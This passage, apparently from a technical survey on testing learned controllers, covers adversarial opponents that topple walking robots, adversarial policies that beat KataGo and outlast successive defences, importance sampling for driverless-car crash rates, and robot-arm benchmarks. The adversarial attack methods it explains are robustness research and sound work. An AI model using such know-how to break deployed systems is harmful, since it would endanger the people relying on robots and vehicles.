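The results at 2° and 3° suggest measuring robustness by the smallest budget at which an opponent can still make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues did this for pushes. They trained each opponent on many force limits and gave it the current limit as an input, so it could attack at any budget. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up.

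They compared three versions of a walking policy: one trained without random pushes, one trained with random pushes of up to 100 N, and one made by training the second version further against an opponent. They tested the third version against a newly trained opponent. The smallest force that caused a fall was lowest for the first version, higher for the second and highest for the third, with a marked gain on uneven ground. Training with random pushes therefore left weaknesses that training against an opponent reduced.

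This measure can only overestimate robustness. If an opponent needs 60 N, the true threshold is at most 60 N, and a better opponent might need only 40 N. A comparison between two robots is therefore fair only if their opponents are equally good at attacking them.

The competition policy also improved when Shi and colleagues retrained it with a 5% chance of facing the opponent instead of ordinary random disturbances. New opponents then failed to topple it even with orientation errors of 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot. Normal walking changed little, with the error in following speed commands shifting by no more than 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

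Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the simpler policy with pushes mainly along the direction of travel. The first opponent made the robot fall by pushing it from the left. After retraining on that attack, the policy withstood pushes from the left but remained vulnerable to pushes from the right, even though the robot's two sides are nearly mirror images. Fixing that took a second opponent and a second round of retraining.

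### Which attacks are natural enough to matter

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) require an attack to be natural, meaning that it must lead to a state that is physically possible in the situation. An attacker may shift a drone slightly, as turbulence would, but may not make an obstacle appear from nowhere or turn off gravity. To construct an attack, the researchers take a safe run, move the machine by a small amount ε at some moment, and let the policy continue from there.

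That rule determines the kind of disturbance allowed but not its size. For the F16 fighter and the simpler systems, Xiong and colleagues used the range of starting states supplied with each benchmark. The simulated walking robots had no such range, so the researchers started with ε = 0.001 and raised it until random disturbances caused at least one failure in every policy for that robot. This guarantees that every policy has a failure to find, but it bases the limit on the policies' weaknesses instead of the bumps and gusts a real robot would meet. The 3° limit for ANYmal has a better basis because it comes from measured errors.

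Some natural disturbances also make failure unavoidable. A robot that is already pitching forward fast enough will fall whatever its policy does, so the fall is not evidence against the policy. The TaxiNet studies dealt with this by choosing recoverable starting states or by mapping what an aircraft with perfect position estimates could do. Without such a check, a failure count includes unavoidable failures along with those caused by bad decisions.

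Xiong and colleagues searched for attacks with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how close each disturbance comes to causing a failure and uses it to choose the next one. They then added a shield that detects dangerous states and switches control to a backup policy. They tested the shield both by counting how many attacks on the original policy it stopped and by searching again with the shield in place. The last two columns below show how much the two results can differ.

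| System | Failures, random disturbances | Failures, searched disturbances | Old attacks stopped by shield | Fewer unsafe states in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28% |
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 23% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1.47% | 11.78% | 88.7% | 91% |
| F16 fighter | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 97% |

The shield stopped nearly all the old attacks on the humanoid, but a new search still found 77% as many unsafe states as before. For the F16, the two tests gave consistent results. Testing with only the old attacks would not have revealed this difference between the humanoid and the F16.

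### What adversarial training costs a robot

Retraining on attacks cost ANYmal very little, but other robots have paid heavily for it. The standard method, adversarial training, replaces the average error on the training data with the average of the worst errors nearby:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)), with the maximum over all |δ| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is the correct output, and L measures the error. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, applied this method and a generalisation of it to a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away.

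A network's errors can be transient, systematic or conditional. In a transient error, the network fails on one input but handles all the inputs around it correctly. A systematic error affects every input, as when a steering network always pulls to one side. A conditional error is concentrated in one region of inputs, such as those with an object close ahead.

The robot had two networks. One used camera images to recognize the hand gestures that switched the robot on and off, and the other turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven moves. Lechner and colleagues used adversarial training for the camera network, with changes of one or two brightness levels out of 255. For the laser network, they specified sets of readings in which an obstacle was less than 20 cm ahead, then trained the network until they could prove that it would not output a forward move for any of them. They made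 this requirement stricter in three steps, for example by counting an obstacle that only one laser beam detected.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Laser, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Laser, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Laser, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |
| Camera, standard | 98.4% | 2 harmful misreadings |
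| Camera, 1 brightness level | 92.8% | 2 harmful misreadings |
| Camera, 2 brightness levels | 71.9% | 18 harmful misreadings |

The standard laser network completed every scenario, but an attacker could construct readings that made it drive at a large object 10 cm away. The networks proven not to do this failed at ordinary tasks such as driving down a narrow hallway. The level 1 and 2 networks failed only while moving forwards, near the edge of the forbidden region, so their errors are conditional. The camera network's errors were scattered over all the scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues class them as transient. A steering network can misread one frame with little effect, but a single gesture misread by the camera network could switch the robot on and leave it on.

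The evidence comes from seven scenarios and apparently one network per setting. In the camera experiment, Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers, and at two brightness levels the network got just 32.5% of the altered training images right, about what guessing among three gestures would give, so it had hardly learned the task. The paper also offers a theorem that errors will be larger outside the protected regions than inside. But the proof assumes that training pushes the error inside below some threshold and that the error elsewhere stays above it, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

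A larger follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested 456 models on three tasks and confirmed that adversarial training reduces ordinary performance. Larger networks, newer designs and better training methods helped a little, but the loss of ordinary performance was still about ten times the gain in robustness. In a driving simulator, no network trained against large perturbations could keep the car on the road reliably. No network trained to resist tiny pixel changes coped with autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data.

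Later work on robot movement is more encouraging. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that a policy under constant attack becomes overly cautious instead of fixing its weaknesses. They therefore penalize the opponent by λ for each step at which it interferes, so it learns to attack only at the few moments when the robot is most vulnerable. They report better balance and agility on a real humanoid. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training against altered actions improved resilience with no loss of normal performance. But most of the adversarial training methods it lists for robot control were tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

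In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people disturbed the scene while an operator recorded demonstrations for a robot arm. The resulting policy tried again when its gripper failed to grasp an object, and it performed better in unfamiliar scenes than the same model trained on ordinary demonstrations. These disturbances resemble the pushes on the steering wheel that made Codevilla and colleagues' recordings more informative.

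The good and bad results may differ because of what the training required. The ANYmal policy faced its opponent for a small share of its training, and recovering from a push is part of walking well. Lechner and colleagues required correct behaviour on every altered input, including patterns that no camera or laser would produce. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it by applying both kinds of training to the same robot.

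### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go provides a cleaner test of whether a fix lasts, although it is not a physical control task. The rules specify exactly what the opponent may do, so nobody can blame a defeat on an unrealistic disturbance, and the result of the game determines whether the policy failed.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search looks ahead from the current position. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

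Wang and colleagues trained their opponent in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained opponent would lose every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training the opponent took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

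They then trained a new opponent against the patched program and found a different weakness. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Training the opponent took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

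This opponent plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. It wins only by exploiting one gap in KataGo's play. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the opponent's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from such positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

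### Three defences and new opponents

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three more thorough defences would hold. The first was the work KataGo's own developers had been doing for more than a year. The second was nine rounds of alternating defence and attack, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

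| Defended program | New opponent's method | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's computing, relative to program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
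| After nine rounds | Ring, opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The computing figures include the training of any earlier opponent used as a starting point. Training the opponent that beat the May 2024 network took only about 293 more days on a single graphics processor, or 0.7% of the computing used to train the network itself. The transformer's figure looks high because the transformer was trained only briefly.

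All three defences worked against known attacks. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo beat the opponent it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it generally kept beating the earlier ones. The defences also made new attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the ring opponents' win rate fell from 97% against the original KataGo to 75% against the May 2024 network and 59% after nine rounds. The separately trained opponent in the table won only 4% of games at that level. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a human beginner can learn from a short explanation.

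Failed attacks were also poor evidence of robustness. In three of the nine rounds, the new opponent did relatively badly, which made KataGo seem robust, but the final opponent beat all those versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier opponents had got stuck in training. The opponents that failed to topple the retrained ANYmal could have got stuck too.

The reason that a fixed set misleads can be put in one line. If A is a fixed set of attacks, B is everything the budget allows, and F(π, a) is the harm that attack a does to policy π, then

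max F(π, a) over A ≤ max F(π, a) over B

When testers first build A by searching for attacks on π, the two sides may be nearly equal. Retraining on A lowers the left side but does not necessarily lower the right. Testers can learn about the right side only by searching again, this time for attacks on the retrained policy.

In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This gives them some hope, because a way of generating varied attacks with less computing might allow a defender to cover many more. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle of defence and new attack in other neural networks and attributes it to defences that work against one attack but seldom against different ones.

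Recent robot studies show that some defences carry over to new tasks. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a real robot arm succeeded in 68.0% of trials normally, but in only 20.3% when printed adversarial patterns were in view. Training against the patterns raised the second figure to 48.5%, and reusing what the model had learned from adversarial training on other tasks raised it to 45.8%. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) uses one AI agent to propose hard scenes while another improves a robot's control program. After two cycles, the programs were also more robust on a second benchmark. Neither study shows that the improved system can resist a new opponent trained against it.

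### Weather and enemies

Wind does not change in response to a robot's policy. If an update lets the robot withstand a gust that once toppled it, the fix remains useful for as long as the updated policy is in use. When weather is the only source of disturbances, the total probability of all harmful cases matters more than the worst case, and a remaining weakness that requires a perfectly timed sequence of errors may be too unlikely to matter.

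Retraining changes the controller, so testers still need a new search afterward, even if the weather conditions stay the same. TaxiNet did worse overall after its testers added images of the runway crossing to its training data. Rare events also happen more often in large fleets. If a harmful sequence occurs by chance once in a million hours, 10,000 robots each working ten hours a day will encounter it about every ten days.

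People can learn a machine's weaknesses without meaning any harm. Drivers who discover that a cautious car always gives way may start cutting in front of it, so the traffic it meets becomes harder to handle than the traffic in its tests.

Adaptive opponents are a direct concern for robots that attackers can reach through a network. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, had AI coding agents write attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. Over eight generations, each side revised its programs after seeing the other's code. The car's third-generation defence brought it to its goal in all five matches, but in the fourth generation one attacker exploited a rule in that defence and caused a collision. The defended humanoid fared worse, completing its 3 m walk in only 11 of 90 trials against attacks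 that could stop an undefended robot.

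## Estimating crash rates from deliberately dangerous traffic

To estimate a crash rate on the road from the failures in an adversarial test set, testers have to reweight each failure to correct for how much more common they made the danger involved. The standard statistical method is importance sampling.

### Weighting each failure by its real probability

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary operation and f(x) the chance that the controller fails in it. The failure rate is then

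r = Σ p(x) f(x)

Random testing draws cases from p and counts the failures. Suppose the testers instead draw cases from another distribution, q, which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from q, in which each failure has weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The testers therefore run n cases from q, add up the weights of the failures, and divide by n. If the tests make a danger 400 times more common than it is in real traffic, each failure it causes counts as 1/400 of a failure.

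As an example, suppose a car's trips are of three kinds:

| What happens on the trip | Probability in traffic, p | Probability in the test, q | Weight, p/q | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.989 | 0.2 | 4.945 | 0 |
| Another car cuts in closely | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 1% |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 5% |

The true crash rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.05, or 1.5 crashes per 10,000 trips. A test of 10,000 trips drawn from q would typically include 40 crashes after cut-ins and 200 after hard braking, a raw rate of 2.4%. The weights reduce these to 40 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.0025 = 1.5 crashes, which matches the true rate. Ten thousand ordinary trips would also give 1.5 crashes on average, but more than a fifth of such tests would have no crashes. Matching the precision of the weighted test would take about 580,000 ordinary trips.

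The method underestimates the crash rate if q leaves out a cause of crashes. If the testers overlook hard braking and give it a probability of zero, the estimate settles at 1 crash per 10,000 trips, a third too low, and further trips only make them more confident in it. A very small probability is hardly better. With q = 0.0001 for hard braking, its weight is 10, and a test of 10,000 trips includes about one such case. About 19 in 20 tests would then contain no braking crash and give an estimate near 1 per 10,000, while the remaining one would contain a braking crash and give about 11 per 10,000. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the right answer, but nearly every individual test gives a figure that is too low, with no sign of a problem.

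A mistake in p, the share of trips on which drivers brake hard, is just as serious. If drivers really brake hard on one trip in 100, the true rate is 6 per 10,000, four times the estimate. Running more test trips wouldn't reveal the mistake, because p comes from outside the test.

The weights also affect the upper limit that a test without crashes puts on the crash rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary trips without a crash give a limit of 3 per 10,000. If the n trips are drawn from q instead, the limit is 3/n times the largest weight of any case that could end in a crash. In the example, this weight is 0.025 if uneventful trips never end in a crash, so 10,000 trips give a limit of 0.075 per 10,000, which is 40 times lower. If uneventful trips can end in a crash, the largest weight is 4.945 and the limit is about 15 per 10,000, which is higher than the limit from ordinary trips.

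### Learning from a controller's weaker versions

To choose q well, testers need some idea of where the controller fails, which is hard to get when the controller almost never fails. In the DeepMind study *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got this information from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller.

Uesato and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In the first, a policy drives alone around a racetrack. Each test case is a track shape described by 12 numbers, and hitting a wall is a failure. In the second, a humanoid body must stay standing from a given starting pose, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 m. To make sure every starting pose was recoverable, they took the poses from successful runs by a separately trained policy.

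After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would therefore need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took. But the policy had fallen much more often during training. Uesato and colleagues used records from its last 200,000 training episodes to train a second network, which predicts the probability of failure from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions.

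To find a failure, they drew 10,000 poses at random, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run ended in a fall. Predicting risk takes little compute, so nearly all the compute goes to the runs.

To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictor to set q. The variance of the estimate depends on Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). In the trip example, the best test would be about 82% cut-ins and 18% hard braking, and would reduce the number of trips needed by about another 40%. In practice, the program draws a case from p and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f.

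| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five policies) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The second row gives the number of episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The savings are much smaller for estimation than for finding a failure, about 15-fold and 34-fold, because a search can stop at the first failure but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Training the predictor also takes time. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but 70 minutes of training reduced the speedup from several hundred-fold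 to 61-fold.

Better estimates also help developers choose among versions of a policy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in training. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because they had never failed by the end of it. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

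This method assumes that the finished policy fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. The predictor can be wrong about the overall failure rate, because doubling every prediction changes neither the ranking of the cases nor the estimate. But if late training removed one kind of failure and introduced another, the tests would concentrate on the wrong cases and the estimate would probably be too low, as in the example with a token amount of hard braking. Uesato and colleagues make this less likely by having the humanoid predictor assign a higher risk to poses unlike any in its records. They also suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of tests.

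This assumption can fail. The same study also tried a simpler method, rerunning the exact starting poses that had caused falls in training. This produced no falls for one of the five humanoid policies, although that policy still fell from other poses. The assumption is least reliable when developers have just retrained a controller on its known failures, as KataGo's did.

### Traffic that turns dangerous at chosen moments

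A starting pose is a single choice, but traffic involves many drivers who each make a new choice several times a second. The weight of a whole trip is therefore a product over its time steps:

w = Πₖ p(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. Such products can easily get out of hand. If q differs from p by 10% in the same direction at each of 250 steps, the weight changes by a factor of more than 20 billion, and a few trips with huge weights dominate the estimate.

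In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues have the surrounding vehicles follow a model of ordinary driving at most steps, so the ratio of an action's probability in ordinary driving to its probability in the test is exactly 1 at those steps. When one of the vehicles could cause a crash within about a second, a trained network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous manoeuvre. If real drivers would cut in with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.5, a crash that follows has a weight of 0.002.

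Training such a network is difficult because crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no signal. Feng and colleagues therefore use what they call dense reinforcement learning, which keeps only the immediately dangerous steps in the training data and joins them together, so that the trip's outcome rewards or penalizes only decisions made at those moments. They first tried it on a simpler problem, in which eight surrounding cars had only to make the tested car crash. With 99.3% of the steps removed, the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. In one crash, a car cut in from the front right, another moved across from the rear left and a third accelerated from the rear right, boxing in the tested car.

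A network that just maximised crashes would be a poor basis for an estimate, because it might keep causing the same one. For the rate estimates, Feng and colleagues changed the reward to

−w · w_b for a trip that ends in a crash, and 0 otherwise

where w is the trip's weight under the behaviour that the network is learning and w_b is its weight under a fixed behaviour used to collect the training data. On average, w · w_b over these trips equals the sum that determines the variance of the estimate, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate. The network loses most for crashes with large weights, which are those that the test makes too rare. When the researchers collected data with the changing behaviour instead, the network caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

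| Setting | Tests needed, ordinary traffic | Tests needed, trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

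The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Reaching that precision with ordinary traffic takes about 30 crashes, since (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30.

Feng and colleagues checked the result for the two-lane highway by simulating 234 million trips in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. About one trip in 6 million ended in a crash in ordinary traffic, compared with about one in 300 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types, the impact speeds and the distances in near misses. This is good evidence that the weighting works. But at the ordinary-traffic crash rate, the 234 million trips contained only about 37 crashes, so the check is accurate to within roughly a quarter for the overall crash rate and much less accurate for the rarer crash types.

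In the track experiments, a Lincoln saloon running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on a real track among simulated traffic. The speed-ups are the largest in the table but have the weakest support. The figure of 25 million drives must come from a calculation that uses the estimated crash rate, because nobody could drive the track that many times. The stated precision comes from the spread of the 156 results, so it would look just as good even if the tests had missed one kind of crash entirely.

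Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method gives the same estimate, on average, as ordinary simulated traffic. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather or the road surface, so neither estimate includes crashes caused by heavy rain.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An simulated driver with no limits on its behavior can always cause a crash by swerving into the tested car from the next lane. No controller could prevent such a crash, so it is no evidence against the one being tested. It still belongs in the total crash rate, because people in a driverless car can be hurt whoever is at fault. Importance sampling gives it a tiny weight, since real drivers hardly ever swerve like that on purpose. A search without this weighting may find almost nothing but crashes of this kind.

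If another car cuts in at a distance d ahead and the tested car is closing the gap at speed v, the tested car must brake at v²/2d or harder to avoid a crash without swerving. Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower. If it cuts in 20 m ahead, the tested car must brake at 2.5 m/s², which is easy. If it cuts in 5 m ahead, the tested car must brake at 10 m/s², more than most tyres can manage even on a dry road. A reaction time of half a second uses up 5 m of the gap, which raises the required braking to 3.3 m/s² in the first case and makes a crash certain in the second unless the car can swerve.

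Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use this measure to sort cut-ins into five levels, from trivial (needing little or no reaction) to infeasible (no car could avoid a collision). The team, which includes several of the *Nature* study's researchers, proposes two tests that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. One works like a driving test, with set situations such as cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. It leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the hardest of the rest most densely.

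A car that passes every case is certified with a calculated level of confidence. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and it counts a wider range of cases as similar when the case passed is easier. This assumption is reasonable for a smooth control law, but less so for a neural network. For example, Julian and colleagues' taxiing network failed at the gaps between painted dashes, which a test that sampled a few crossing points could have missed.

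One of Liu and colleagues' tests leaves out trivial cases, which fits poorly with a finding they cite, that over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous driving beforehand. Their other test, which estimates a crash rate by importance sampling, includes uneventful driving. But they choose its dangerous moments by calculating when a human driver would be likely to crash. If a driverless car makes mistakes where people don't, few of the tests will target those mistakes.

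Testers can also limit the opponent's behaviour directly. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this to test the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The planner is largely a conventional program of rules and optimisers, but finding its failures poses the same problem as finding those of a learned controller. Each test has one other vehicle, which travels in the same direction as the tested car, starts at a safe distance and keeps to the 40 km/h speed limit. It begins in one of eight positions around the car and may hold its speed, accelerate or brake while it keeps its lane, cuts in or moves out. *SafePlanner* excludes combinations that would only take the vehicle further from the car, which leaves 32.

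They combined these with 30 changes of situation taken from the planner's own code, such as from lane following to a stop sign. A genetic algorithm then altered the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre, favouring tests in which the two vehicles came close or the tested car strayed from its lane. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something, stood still for too long, or didn't complete its trip or an emergency stop.

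The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At least 407 of the failures were not collisions. In one common failure, the car had to cross several lanes to reach its destination. The planner allows a lane change only if the lane centres are no more than 3.8 m apart, but these were 3.88 m apart, so the car stopped without reporting the reason. In another, the planner worked out a new route just after the front of the car had passed a stop line. The planner then no longer registered that the car was at a stop sign, and the car remained stopped indefinitely.

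One of the collisions was clearly avoidable. The system reliably detected a stationary vehicle about 20 m ahead, and full braking would have stopped the car in about 6.5 m, but the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented it from braking that hard. The 20 collisions after cut-ins are harder to judge, because a safe distance at the start doesn't guarantee that the car could have avoided a crash later.

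Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 causes, and the failures from those causes disappeared without apparent side effects. In a separate nine-hour comparison, the method found 10 distinct faults, while random testing found 4. The method is useful for finding faults, but its 520 failures can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody knows how often each test situation occurs in real traffic.

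### Predicted and observed crash rates

The probabilities in p have to come from a model of how people drive. Rahmani and colleagues report that traditional rule-based models reproduce the overall flow of traffic but not the full variety of individual drivers. Researchers increasingly train models on recorded traffic instead. Some of these models use one network to move all the vehicles, and others give each vehicle its own policy. But the recordings contain very few dangerous moments, so even if a model fits ordinary driving well, its estimate of how often drivers do something extreme is a guess.

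Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, show how much depends on that guess. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation around that prediction. They then compared two assumptions about how often the real acceleration differs from the prediction by more than σ standard deviations. One was the usual bell curve. The other was a power law:

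P(difference > σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

With a = 5 and k = −0.21, close to the average for human drivers, 3.7% of accelerations differ by more than five standard deviations, compared with 0.00006% under the bell curve.

When Chen and colleagues simulated human drivers whose behavior followed the bell curve, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles. Real drivers have about two crashes per million miles, so there should have been about 70. When the behavior followed the power law instead, the simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles. The researchers ran the same comparison on a model fitted to recordings of driverless cars, mostly made by Waymo's fleet. With the power law, that model produced 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with an observed range of 0.6 to 1.0.

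The result shows convincingly that a model can fit everyday driving and still be useless for estimating crashes, but it is weaker evidence that the power law gives the right rate. The test statistic that Chen and colleagues report for human drivers implies only about four simulated crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The bell curve was also at a disadvantage, because the network seems to have underestimated the spread. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five true standard deviations, and the figure here was 3.7%. A wider bell curve might have come much closer.

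Liu and colleagues build human error into their simulated traffic instead. At each step, every driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which leads to dangerous cut-ins, missed red lights and similar mistakes. The researchers adjust the probability of each kind of error and rerun the simulation until the mix of crash types matches real statistics, so the match can't count as a successful prediction. But they adjust the errors of human drivers, so the crash rate of a driverless car placed in this traffic would still be a prediction that later driving could confirm or refute.

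Other researchers check whether the simulated crashes are realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that a generator called CrashSim matched the real mix of 16 crash types more closely than competing methods did. It also reproduced where the vehicles hit each other and how drivers braked beforehand. This makes the crashes more useful as test cases, but even a perfect match to the real mix wouldn't show how many miles are driven between crashes.

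None of these studies predicts the crash rate of a particular version of a driving system and then compares the prediction with that version's record on the road. Chen and colleagues come closest with their comparison for driverless cars, but their simulated cars imitated recorded movements and didn't run any company's driving software. Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to compare a version's predicted and actual crash rates.

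## General-purpose robot arms tested one change at a time

Testers need a model of ordinary traffic to estimate a crash rate. Nobody has an equivalent model for a general-purpose robot arm, because its users may put almost any object in front of it and ask for almost anything. Many researchers therefore take tasks the arm already does well, change one thing about the scene or the instruction, and measure how far the success rate falls.

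### From an instruction to a movement

The learned controller in such an arm is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, add a part that outputs movements, and train the whole on recordings of people operating robots. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. The model receives the current images from a main camera and two wrist cameras, plus the main camera's image from one second earlier, and returns the gripper's next 30 positions, orientations and openings. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and repeats the process, so tests normally run in closed loop.

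This training is behaviour cloning, which rewards the model for using anything that predicts the demonstrator's next movement. If a soup tin stands in the same place in every demonstration, the model can learn to reach for that place without learning to find the tin. If each scene always goes with the same task, the model can also learn which task to do from the scene, without using the instruction.

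### Why 99% on LIBERO means little

The most widely used test for these models is LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Developers usually report results on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial varies the position of the target bowl, LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot must move, LIBERO-Goal keeps one scene and varies the task, and LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) has longer tasks.

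The oracle is a list of conditions, such as "the soup is in the basket", and a run succeeds once all of them are true, regardless of how the robot moved. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that when the camera moved, two models often had similar success rates, even though one model's movements in its successful runs had deteriorated much more than the other's.

A larger problem is that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the objects, instructions and goals are identical, and that the starting positions differ too little for a person to see. A model can therefore score well by replaying a memorised movement. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, CogACT2 scored 99.4% on LIBERO and 94.6% on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, while OpenWAM-α dropped from 99.3% to 69.2%.

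### Ten thousand altered tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the 40 tasks in seven ways.

| Factor | What changes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Main camera up to twice as far away, moved 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles, by 0.1 to 0.5 radians overall | 1,550 |
| Wording | Longer, indirect or more complicated instructions | 1,537 |
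| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 1,076 |
| Image noise | Fog and four kinds of blur, at five strengths | 1,601 |
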